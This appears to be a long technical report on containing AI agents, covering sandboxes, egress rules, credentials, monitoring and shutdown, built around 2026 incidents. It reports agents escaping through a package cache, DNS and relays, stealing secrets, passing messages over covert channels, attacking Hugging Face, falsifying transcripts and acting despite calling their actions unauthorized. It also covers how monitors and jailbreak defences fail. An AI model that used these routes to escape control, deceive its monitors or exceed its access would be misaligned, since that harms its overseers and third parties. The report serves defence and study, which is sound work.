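General-purpose assistants are more exposed than coding agents. The best-known is OpenClaw, which can handle a user's email, calendar and files and install extensions written by strangers. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 published vulnerabilities in it within months of its release in November 2025. Some developers have responded with wrappers, such as Docker Sandbox and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which run an existing agent inside a more secure environment. This is sensible because it doesn't rely on the agent's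 own code to enforce the limits, but it helps only if enforcement really happens outside the agent. NemoClaw, one of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, had the same weak separation of privileges as the others.

### Hosted sandboxes and evaluation tools

Hosted services run the code on someone else's servers, which protects the developer's laptop and makes stronger isolation practical. The blogger pncnmnp asked ChatGPT to print the start-up messages of the machine that runs its code, and the first line was "Starting gVisor".

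Developers who build their own agents can choose among many sandbox providers. Blockport's *OpenAI adds sandbox execution to Agents SDK* reports that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents has built-in connections to seven of them, including Daytona, E2B, Cloudflare and Modal. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested versions of Daytona's and E2B's products in their comparative study. If the companies' hosted services resemble those versions, one gives developers a microVM and the other gives them a privileged container on a shared kernel, though both are called sandboxes.

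OpenAI's toolkit also separates the harness from the machine that runs the code, so credentials can stay with the harness. This limits the damage an agent can do if it takes over its sandbox, whichever engine the developer chooses, because the sandbox holds no passwords.

Evaluation tools leave the choice of isolation to the tester. AISI's free framework Inspect runs the agent's loop outside the sandbox and sends only the model's commands inside. Testers pick the sandbox from plug-ins that include containers and virtual machines, so two Inspect tests can have very different isolation. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) instructed models to break out of containers. They put each container inside a virtual machine with no known flaws, so that a model that escaped its container would still be confined.

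The evaluation framework can also leak. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' sandboxes, describes SandboxEval, a test that runs untrusted code in an open-source evaluation framework and checks for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. Running a check like this before each new test environment goes into use would be an easy precaution.

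### Where isolation gives way

The shared kernel is the clearest weakness of containers. In tests where Marchand and colleagues planted known weaknesses, the strongest models of spring 2026 escaped from containers in most attempts. A configuration mistake is therefore likely to let such a model escape, though the tests don't show that it could escape from a patched and well-configured container. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

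The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice before these tests. It considers a hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, the minimum for a strong boundary. It also recommends using a container inside the virtual machine to remove privileges the code doesn't need.

No sandbox engine helps when a trusted program outside the sandbox acts on what the agent produces. Pillar Security found this problem in Cursor and similar tools. The sandbox worked as intended, since the agent was allowed to change the configuration file, but software outside the sandbox treated that file as trusted.

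Like editors, the programs that score test results, display documents, and build and publish new code all have to parse the agent's output. A flaw in a parser could give the agent control of a program outside the sandbox. Astra broke several parsers in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench. The safest approach is to open an agent's output in a second sandbox and to keep agents from changing any settings that outside programs use.

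Checks on the output can also fail because of timing. A harness may confirm that a file is harmless a moment before another program opens it. If the agent can replace the file in between, the check offers no protection. Security specialists call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use vulnerability, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* covers it alongside isolation and access control. The remedy is to copy the file to a place the agent can't change, then check and use that copy.

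### OpenAI's repairs after July

OpenAI's old setup ran containers on virtual machines, which is close to what the National Cyber Security Centre recommends. The two agents that took over those virtual machines in July didn't need to break out of them, because the package cache was an easier way to reach the internet.

After the incident, OpenAI paused all research-cluster runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the paused work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that much of the work involving Astra was still on hold until it could move to more secure environments. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

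Under the new rule in OpenAI's technical report, high-risk or untrusted code from a model must run in "isolated, virtual-machine-based sandboxes" that restrict access to the host. These could be microVMs or larger virtual machines. With either, runs would not share a kernel as long as each had its own virtual machine. An agent that exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel would then control only its own virtual machine.

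The requirement for stronger isolation also covers software that an agent could compromise through the model output it processes. This is probably the most useful part of the repair, because a better engine would not fix that weakness. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack these environments regularly. These attacks could reveal a missed patch or a careless setting before an agent under test finds it.

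The new sandboxes still depend on their monitor or hypervisor having no exploitable flaws. Marchand and colleagues excluded hypervisor escapes from their tests, so their results don't show that this boundary would hold. Astra's success against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system is a reason for caution, although a small monitor like Firecracker has much less code for an attacker to search.

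The security of virtual machines also depends on the systems that manage them. The research cluster that agents took over on July 19 supported OpenAI's virtual machine environments. An administrator of such a cluster can often start, alter or inspect its virtual machines without breaking the barriers between them. OpenAI says its new design assumes that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised. That is the right assumption, but it makes protecting the management systems at least as important as the choice of sandbox.

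A virtual machine would not have blocked the agents' route to Hugging Face either, because an agent in a microVM could have sent the same requests to the package cache.

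## Closing the network paths out of a sandbox

Isolation limits what an agent's code can do to the machine it runs on, and egress control limits what the code can contact. OpenAI had both in July 2026, but its egress rules allowed connections from the sandbox to the package cache and from the cache to the internet.

### From approved addresses to no network

Egress control usually starts with a firewall that denies by default, refusing every outgoing connection unless a rule permits it. Blocking only a list of forbidden addresses works badly against an agent that looks for alternatives, because nobody can list every relay on the internet. In the tests at AISI, where agents had open internet access, one agent used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub. A firewall that denied by default would have refused the connection to Tor.

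The operator then adds approved destinations. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026), a post by the company's president, describes a coding agent that can contact only listed services, including GitHub and Cloudflare. Both run programs for their users, so an agent with an account on either could run a program there that contacts other sites for it. OpenAI reports that its agents did something similar on May 26. Agents that were allowed to fetch web pages put a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service and used it five minutes later to run a Google search.

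A filtering proxy, a server that relays the sandbox's requests and inspects them on the way, can be stricter than a list of addresses. For example, it can allow downloads from a site and refuse uploads. However, it has to decrypt encrypted traffic to inspect it, which makes it a valuable target. A request to read a page can also carry information out, because the agent chooses the text of the page's address. Replies can be just as hard to judge. In July, OpenAI's agents had an outside screenshot service collect data for them, and they read the answer from the picture.

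A web cache serves stored copies of pages instead of making live requests, and a package cache does the same for software. Both protect the sandbox much better if they hold a fixed collection. A cache that fetches missing items on demand is really a proxy, because the agent's requests still cause internet traffic. OpenAI now limits high-risk work to stored web content and can allow live fetching for other research case by case.

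With complete disconnection, the sandbox has no network at all beyond the channel that carries commands in and results out. For the agent that is fixing the online store's software, the options compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | What it has to do without |
|---|---|---|
| Approved destinations | Use whole sites, including posting to them | Any site that nobody listed |
| Filtering proxy | Read documentation and download files | Uploads, if the filter recognises them |
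| Cached web content | Read pages that the service has stored | Recent or obscure pages |
| Package cache | Install packages and whatever they depend on | The rest of the web |
| Complete disconnection | Edit and test code with what staff loaded beforehand | Any package that nobody foresaw |

### A path through four machines

Egress rules apply to one connection at a time, but an agent can use several connections in a row. Whether it can get out is a reachability problem on a graph, where each machine is a point and each permitted connection is an arrow. The agent can reach the internet if a chain of arrows leads there and it can take over each machine along the way or use it as a relay.

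Suppose a laboratory has a sandbox, a results server, a package cache and a connection to the internet, which counts as the fourth point. The sandbox sends its output to the results server and gets packages from the cache. The results server gets its own updates from the cache, and the cache fetches packages from the internet. That makes four arrows, none of which joins the sandbox to the internet. Removing them one at a time gives:

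| Link removed | Path that remains |
|---|---|
| Sandbox → cache | Sandbox → results server → cache → internet |
| Sandbox → results server | Sandbox → cache → internet |
| Results server → cache | Sandbox → cache → internet |
| Cache → internet | None |

Only the last removal closes every path. An administrator who found agents misusing the cache would probably cut the first link, since that is where the misuse appears. Agents would still have a path out, but to use it they would also have to take over the results server, which is harder.

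The table assumes that the agent can compromise both servers. If nobody could take over the cache or make it forward requests, the sandbox would be safe with all four links in place. OpenAI was in effect relying on this, but its agents found several previously unknown flaws in the cache. Cutting the cache's internet link works even if the cache has flaws, but the laboratory then needs another way to supply packages. For example, staff could download a set on a separate machine, check it and copy it into the cache on a schedule, so that the agent's requests never cause the cache to contact the internet. After the incident, OpenAI went further and removed the cache product from this research environment.

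The drawing must also include links that an agent could create. On July 19, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to set up load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to machines inside. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. Without such controls, an agent that gains administrator access can create new network links.

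### How separate agents communicate

A shared service can also connect agents to one another without any container failing, as the package cache did at OpenAI. Butler Lampson described this kind of problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its author. Lampson listed ways the program might do so. It could save a file that the author reads later, hide the data in the bill for its services, which the author has a legitimate reason to see, or vary its load on the machine while another program measures how busy the machine is. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for passing information at all.

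Under one of Lampson's rules, if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second program must be confined too. A package cache with a known route to the internet and unknown flaws breaks this rule. OpenAI's new ban on "direct or transitive" internet access for high-risk work, introduced 53 years after Lampson's rule, imposes much the same requirement.

The message boards at OpenAI were not very covert, since they consisted of ordinary files and later of folder names. Blocking one place to write had little effect because almost anything that one agent can change and another can see can carry a message. Even a cache that accepts no files can do so if it fetches packages on demand. One agent can send a single yes or no by requesting an unusual package or leaving it alone, and another can read the answer by requesting the same package and timing how quickly the cache supplies it.

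Channels like this are slow, but even one bit a second adds up to 10,800 bytes a day, or roughly 1,800 words of English. A 256-bit cryptographic key would take a little over four minutes. The private 731-megabyte file that OpenAI's agents took from a Hugging Face user's account would take about 185 years, and a terabyte of model weights about 250,000 years. A defender can therefore ignore a channel this slow when guarding against stolen weights, but not when guarding against agents sharing passwords. The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems treated channels slower than one bit a second as acceptable in most settings, but they weren't written with a thousand cooperating programs in mind, all willing to wait a day for a key.

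The surest way to stop agents in different runs from communicating through shared services is to give each run its own copy of every service. A cheaper option is a shared cache whose contents no agent can change. Agents could then signal each other through the cache only by changing how busy it is. Neither measure would stop agents from communicating through a public website. Agents at AISI did so on GitHub, so including GitHub on a list of approved sites may give agents a way to exchange messages.

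### Keys that expire and keys that everyone shares

Many of the arrows in the drawing represent links that require the right credential. Limiting credentials therefore removes links that a firewall has to leave open.

Keys should expire quickly to limit how long a stolen one can be used. A service uses a signing key to mark the credentials it issues as genuine. If OpenAI had replaced the cache's signing key in time, the old copy that agents reused on July 19 would not have worked. Expiry helps less during an attack, since the agents on May 26 needed only five minutes to build and use their relay. It also fails if the ordinary credentials expire but the signing key does not, because anyone with the signing key can make new credentials.

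A credential should grant as little access as possible. A download token, for instance, should only let its holder fetch packages for one project. Docker's president gives some agents no credentials at all. Instead, a program outside the sandbox, called a broker, holds the credential and accepts only certain requests, so the agent can query a database without having its password. An agent can also attack the broker, but a program that accepts a few fixed requests offers much less to attack than a whole package manager.

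Sharing a credential undoes much of the benefit of the other two limits. When many agents log in with the same one, the service can't tell which files belong to which agent, so it can't keep the agents apart, and its records don't show which agent did what. Revoking the credential cuts off every job that uses it, so staff have a reason to hesitate. Agents also began an attack in June by turning OpenAI's shared credential for the cache into an administrator's credential.

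Removing the shared credential in early July didn't stop the agents from starting another message board. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent created the new board's folders with requests that carried no credential. On July 9, the cache also issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. Separate keys do little until a service refuses anonymous access, which works like a shared key that nobody can revoke.

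### What three layers are worth

The arithmetic behind OpenAI's advice to use several independent controls is attractive. Suppose that an attempt to get out has to pass three barriers, and that each barrier fails in one attempt out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same attempt with a probability of

(1/100)³ = 1/1,000,000.

The word "independent" matters a great deal here. Suppose instead that some of each barrier's failures come from a weakness that all three share, such as a single password that opens all of them. Each barrier on its own still fails once in 100 attempts, but the combined risk changes:

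| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all three barriers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the three barriers together are about a hundred times weaker than in the simple calculation. If every failure has a common cause, the second and third barriers add nothing. Common causes are easy to miss because the barriers can look different. For example, a container, a firewall and a proxy may all take their settings from one management system, and an administrator of that system could open all three.

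A second assumption is that the agent starts afresh with every attempt. OpenAI writes that a group of agents facing independent controls has to get past all of them "simultaneously". That's true if somebody closes each hole before the agents find the next one. But if an agent can break the first barrier, keep what it gained and go on to the second, it needs about 100 attempts per barrier on average, so it would get past all three after about 300 attempts, not a million. OpenAI's agents came close to this, because they stored tools and stolen credentials in the cache for other agents to pick up. Whether the odds multiply across layers therefore depends partly on wiping shared storage between runs, replacing keys and noticing the first break-in.

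### OpenAI's two network layers

OpenAI first responded on July 20 by cutting off all outgoing network access for jobs in this research environment. It also deleted the private links to the web-fetching service and blocked access to the package cache.

The permanent design has two independent layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster around it. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox should still face the cluster's controls. OpenAI says the aim is to ensure that no single compromise of a workload or supporting service gives access to the internet or to other internal networks.

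In the four-machine drawing, the path from the sandbox through the cache breaks this rule because the agent needs to compromise only the cache. The longer path through the results server meets the rule, since that path takes two compromises. The rule clearly improves on the old arrangement, but two is a low number for agents that have already chained several unknown flaws together.

Within about a month of OpenAI's announcement, an agent there had found another way around internet restrictions. Cerrudo (2026) reported on September 28, in *OpenAI AI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions via DNS*, that the agent had used an unintended DNS route and that OpenAI had then paused tool-using work with its most capable models. DNS is the internet's directory, which turns website names into numerical addresses. A network can block a machine's connections but still answer its DNS lookups, and the server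 that answers may forward them to servers outside the network. In the drawing, that server is a fifth machine with links to both sides.

This doesn't show that two layers are a bad idea. In August some of OpenAI's research was still waiting for upgrades, so the agent may have been working where the new controls weren't complete. If both layers were in place, they shared a gap, and the second added no protection on that route.

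### Testing the boundary

A network diagram can be wrong, and the only way to check it is to try the connections from inside the sandbox. The simplest test is to try loading a public web page, which would have revealed the open connection at Irregular. A fuller test includes attempts at a name lookup, a forbidden operation on each approved service and a connection to a neighbouring sandbox. If any of these attempts succeeds, the run shouldn't start.

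Networks change, so one round of testing isn't enough. OpenAI notes that gaps often come from human error, or from several unrelated changes over days or weeks that are each harmless on their own. The company plans to have models do the testing, which makes sense because they can repeat it after every change.

A failed break-out is much weaker evidence about a sandbox's security than a successful one. OpenAI's rebuilt cache withstood three attempts on July 6, but another succeeded about 35 hours later. A boundary that has resisted one model also needs another test before a stronger model runs behind it, because Astra broke far more of the software in Sandbox Bench than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

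A search for misconfigurations can also miss risky access that was granted on purpose. On July 7, AISI published a case study in which its engineers used frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. Less than three weeks later, agents on AISI's systems began acting against real people over the internet. The exercise would probably not have prevented this, because AISI had opened the connection deliberately. A better test compares the agent's access with what its task requires, whether or not that access was intended.

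### Standards for evaluators

Irregular tested models for several developers, so a common standard for test environments could have protected all of them. Official bodies have published useful guidance since August 2026, but none of it is yet a standard that an evaluator could pass or fail.

The most relevant document is *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published on November 12. It covers tests where agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests where the model's own safeguards are reduced. It advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, to use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. The advice is sound,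 and most of it responds to something that went wrong during the summer. But it is only guidance, and it doesn't cover agents in ordinary use.

AISI first paused its own riskiest cyber evaluations and promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made these changes by October 1, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI's guidelines already recommended fitting the sandbox to the evaluation. The lapse in July happened mostly because AISI had not reconsidered an old decision about internet access as models improved.

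AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 12, 2026) proposes working with AI companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. AISI says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, has moved more slowly on this problem. In September its *Publications* page listed no standard for containing agents under test. The nearest item, a brief on security practices for AI agents, dated from June 3, before the attack on Hugging Face. In November the Forum proposed a severity rating for ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*), but these safeguards are often already off in a cyber evaluation.

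A short standard could have made a difference in July. It could require a diagram of every path out of the environment, a minimum number of separate compromises needed to escape by each path, and a record of a boundary test before each run. An outsider could check all three without seeing the model.

### What a closed network costs

Every control in this section also stops some legitimate work. Docker reports that in practice, short-lived credentials expire during long tasks and narrow egress rules break package installation. Teams then loosen one control after another until the agent works again. Docker argues convincingly that people notice an overly strict rule within minutes but don't notice an overly loose one until there is an incident. The company sells sandboxes and tools for managing such rules, so it has an interest in making the problem seem manageable. It does concede that no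 vendor's technology, including its own, would have made the July attack a non-event.

Blocking an agent's network access may also give it a reason to attack. OpenAI found that during training, its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. The first attempt to misuse the cache, in May, fits this pattern. Restoring the connection would be the wrong remedy, because agents at AISI misused the internet access they had. But disconnecting a sandbox without checking that the task can be done offline creates the same conditions in which OpenAI's agents began looking for a way out.

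The strongest argument for leaving a connection open is that an agent without the internet may score lower than it would in a real attack. Testers can make up much of the difference by loading common tools and saved copies of relevant web pages beforehand, but they can't foresee everything a strong agent would look for, so some scores will still be too low. AISI now requires a justification before it grants internet access. This seems right, because an open connection can harm people who never agreed to take part, whereas a low score is a problem for the people who use the test.

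Ordinary work offers more room for compromise, because different jobs need different tools and network access. Docker's president uses several agents with separate environments. The research agent can reach the whole internet but has no compiler, no package manager and no access to source code or production passwords. The coding agent has a full set of tools but can contact only services on an approved list. The split limits what either agent can steal or damage. It is less effective at keeping the research agent from attacking other systems, because a model that can write its own tools may not need the ones its owner removed.

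## Detecting an agent that leaves its bounds and stopping it

When an agent gets past its sandbox and network rules, the damage depends on how soon somebody stops it. A monitor has to record the unusual activity and raise an alert. A person then has to judge whether the alert is serious, and a command has to stop the right agent.

In the 2026 incidents, ordinary security tools raised alarms at both OpenAI and AISI, but neither had monitoring designed to follow the agents' work during those tests. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was that the agents "weren't being monitored". He is right that this dedicated monitoring was missing, but his description is a little too simple because it leaves out the alarms.

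### What each kind of monitor can detect

Network logs record which machines contacted each other, when, and how much data they exchanged. This kind of monitoring triggered AISI's alert on July 28, after data left a test machine through Tor. It is much harder to infer a connection's purpose from these logs. OpenAI's sandboxes regularly needed to contact the package cache, and a list of connections looks the same whether an agent is fetching a package or using the cache as a relay.

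Identity logs record which credential someone used and what they did with it. OpenAI's alert on July 19 was about unusual requests from accounts connected with the cache. These logs are much less useful when many agents share a credential, as they did at OpenAI until July.

Host sensors are programs that record events on a machine, such as an ordinary account gaining administrator rights. They can reveal that an agent has broken out of a container, even if it then contacts nobody. But an agent that controls the whole machine may be able to interfere with the sensor, so the records need to go to another machine immediately.

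A decoy credential is a fake password or key that defenders leave where no legitimate job would use it. Any attempt to log in with it is suspicious, so decoys cause few false alarms. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception, along with more host sensors and automatic tests of whether its controls work. Decoys are well suited to detecting agents like the ones in July, which collected credentials wherever they could, but they can't detect an agent that never tries to use one.

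Automated action review checks an action before it happens, while all of these methods report it afterwards. In OpenAI's Codex, a second model can read each tool call that needs extra permissions and either block it or ask the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on some of the records from July and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The experiment was preliminary, and in normal use the reviewer might never receive an ordinary request to a package cache, because it needs no extra permission.

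Chain-of-thought monitoring is the automated reading of a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous or forbidden action. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly review another model's actions, its reasoning or both. The reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, and can contain information that a network log would not. During the attack on Hugging Face, for example, one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", then decided that finding a solution mattered more.

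AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening.

The record a monitor reads also has to be accurate. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Keeping the main record outside the agent's sandbox is still a sensible precaution.

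### A race against the agent

Detection limits the damage only if

detection time + decision time + shutdown time < time the agent needs to reach something valuable.

All of these times run from the agent's first forbidden step. The incidents of 2026 show how defenders can lose this race at different stages (times are in UTC):

| Incident | Start | Alert | Stop | What agents reached before the stop |
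|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package cache | June 26, 20:15 | June 27 | July 5 | Full control of the cache |
| Hugging Face | July 8, 00:06 | None at OpenAI until July 19 | None; the runs ended by themselves | Hugging Face's secrets after 76 hours; commands on its servers after 88 hours |
| OpenAI's research cluster | July 19 or earlier | July 19, 12:03 | July 19, from 17:37 | 956 secrets at 14:43; control of a host machine at 15:59 |
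| AISI's cyber test | July 25 | July 28 | Within an hour of the alert | Real people and GitHub |

AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, but the alert came three days late. AISI acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

OpenAI had the opposite problem in June, when the alert came within a day but the on-call staff let the run continue. Some employees had known about the agents' message board since May, although Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes it as unknown to OpenAI's employees. The article also quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". More logs would not have helped much here, because the failure was in how staff interpreted the signs and passed them on.

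The attack on Hugging Face gave defenders their best chance to stop the agents in time. After reaching the internet, the agents took more than three days to get Hugging Face's first secrets, so someone who read the cache's records once a day would have had several chances to catch them. Defenders can't count on that much time again, because GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the Zero Energy network took just over five hours.

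### The 30-minute rule

According to OpenAI's August 18 post, its new monitoring system uses classifiers to check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

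In the most severe cases, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The reversed burden of proof matters more than the exact number of minutes. Under the new rule, the staff who let the run continue on June 27 would have needed proof that the alert was false, but they already knew the scanning was real.

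The rule could also have helped on July 19, when a pause by 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the alert came from a general security tool, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. They couldn't have paused the right runs until they knew which ones were responsible. OpenAI is developing tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task.

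Detecting an agent's misbehavior earlier can help more than responding to it faster. At 03:12 on July 11, an agent prepared the dataset that would make Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets. It uploaded the dataset at 04:35, and the servers disclosed the first secrets three minutes later. By 05:04, Hugging Face's credentials were on the message board.

If a monitor had noticed the preparation immediately, and OpenAI had then used the full 30 minutes for the alert and another 30 for the decision, the pause would have come at 04:12, 23 minutes before the upload. If the first sign had been the upload itself, the alert could have arrived at 05:05, a minute after the credentials appeared on the board. This is a good argument for monitoring an agent's reasoning and its work inside the sandbox as well as its network traffic.

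Some attacks, like the five-minute relay of May 26, are too fast for any procedure that waits for a person. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. The eventual goal, according to OpenAI's August 26 post, is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

Evaluations are a good place to start using automatic shutdown, because a mistaken stop wastes some computing time and staff can rerun the test. In a customer's live system, a mistaken stop could itself do real damage.

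### OpenAI's test on its own incident

Before July, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring on many of its most advanced training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. It later found that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is encouraging because it suggests that the agents' reasoning and actions revealed their behaviour in time. But it is weaker evidence than a test on unseen cases, because OpenAI had already studied the incident and used it to improve its monitor's recall (the share of dangerous behaviour it catches) for the kinds of behaviour involved. A better test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had never examined, such as those at AISI, mixed with harmless runs to measure false alarms.

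The July attack was also unusually easy to notice because so many agents took part. METR counted more than 50 on the main message board within a few hours of its first message. Suppose that a poor monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each of 50 agents, independently of the others. The chance that it would flag at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

The same monitor would miss a lone agent nine times out of ten, so success against a large group is weak evidence that a monitor would catch a single agent.

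A page also doesn't stop anything until somebody acts on it. "More than a day" before the breach could mean the early hours of July 10, and by then the agents had already broken into the application that Modal's customer had left open.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators who worked with METR, complained that AI analysis of the agents' transcripts was "often missing key details". Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes him and infers that chain-of-thought monitoring may not be a particularly effective defence. That inference goes too far, because reconstructing the motives of hundreds of agents is much harder than noticing that one of them is attacking a real company.

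Greenblatt's experience is more worrying for the half hour after an alert, when staff may have to work out what an agent did from a very long transcript. They will probably rely on an AI summary, and a confident but wrong summary could persuade them that the alert is false. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

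### False alarms

OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for its monitors. This is a serious omission because dangerous runs are rare, so even a low rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones.

Let *p* be the share of runs that are dangerous, *r* the monitor's recall and *f* the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. The probability that an alert is genuine is then

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

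Anthropic's first count of its own incidents gives a *p* of about one in 23,500. With a recall of 90%, a monitor would catch about four dangerous runs in every 100,000. The number of false alarms depends on *f*:

| Harmless runs flagged | False alarms per 100,000 runs | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 260 |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 1 in 27 |
| 0.01% | 10 | A little over 1 in 4 |

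Under the 30-minute rule, 1,000 severe false alarms could take up 500 hours of three teams' time. Staff who see hundreds of false alerts for every real one would also be tempted to clear alerts without much thought or raise the threshold for sending them.

Monitoring in stages reduces the number of false pages. If the first stage flags 1% of harmless runs and the second clears 99 of every 100 of those, only 0.01% of harmless runs lead to a false page. But both stages must flag a dangerous run for it to be caught. If each stage catches 95% of dangerous runs, the two together catch about 90%, assuming their mistakes are independent.

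### Cost and coverage

Monitoring in stages also saves money because the expensive investigators examine only what the first classifiers flag. OpenAI estimates that monitoring still adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) that it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company does not intend to pass this cost on to customers and did not reveal what share of its total compute it monitors. If the share were half, monitoring would add about 10% to the total.

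A cost of this size gives any developer a reason to monitor only some of its work, as OpenAI did before July. It concentrated on the workloads it considered highest-risk. These did not include the ExploitGym runs, even though the agents in them had been told to attack software. A better monitor would not have helped, because it would not have covered those runs.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI aims to cover all workloads in which a model has tools, but until then less capable models can fall outside the requirement. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to save money if an agent needs real skill to do harm, but it is less reasonable where a misconfiguration has left a connection open, since a weaker model could use that too.

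### Why a stop command may not end an incident

Stopping a model prevents it from issuing more commands, but it doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. Programs that an agent started may keep running, and passwords that it copied still work until someone revokes them. On July 19, for example, agents could reuse the stolen signing keys even if the agents that had stolen them were no longer running.

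OpenAI also had to find what the agents had changed in its own systems. An agent created an administrator account in the cache at 16:48 on July 19. The account still existed more than seven hours after OpenAI began stopping the runs. Responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages, wiped and reinstalled machines they knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

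Other agents may keep running after the first ones are stopped. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the family of research models behind the attack had been shut down. On July 29, they found another version from the same family still running with little traffic. If a developer can take days to find every copy of a model on its own machines, a shutdown tool needs an accurate list of running copies as well as a fast way to stop them.

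The hardest changes to reverse are on systems that belong to someone else. The agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, and stopping the agents at OpenAI would not have removed it. Agents had also copied private data into public datasets, and nobody can recall copies that others may have downloaded. After its own incident, AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what an agent had left there.

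A developer has no authority to change another company's passwords or clean its servers, so part of stopping an incident is warning the affected organisations quickly. OpenAI's warning reached Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself.

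## Restricting what a model will do and who can use it

A developer can shut down its own agents, but it has much less control over a customer who wants to use an agent to attack somebody. Developers therefore limit what a model will do and who can use the strongest versions.

### From refusals to locked weights

In refusal training, the developer rewards a model for turning down harmful requests. This changes the weights, so the habit goes wherever the weights go. It isn't reliable on its own. OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, notes that Astra still complied with the other 8.5%. An attacker can also keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success,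 the probability of at least one answer in ten attempts would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

System instructions, such as a direction to stay within the task, are easy to change, but customers who build their own harness usually write these instructions themselves.

Safety classifiers run separately from the model, so a prompt that gets past the model's training doesn't switch them off. Some check requests and answers, while others, called activation classifiers, check the model's internal activity. OpenAI added activation classifiers to its cyber safeguards with GPT-5.6.

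*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that such filters fail when an attacker splits an attack into steps that each look harmless. Account monitoring partly solves this by reviewing several conversations together. OpenAI does this for high-risk users, and Astra refuses a broader range of requests from their accounts. Attackers can respond by opening more accounts, which is one reason developers ask for proof of identity before granting the most sensitive access. Developers also release models in stages so that a few trusted users can find problems before the public gets access.

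These measures all work only if nobody but the developer has the weights. A developer can protect the weights by limiting which staff and programs may read them and how fast data can leave the machines that store them. Copying a terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second but more than nine days at ten megabits per second, which gives staff much more time to notice.

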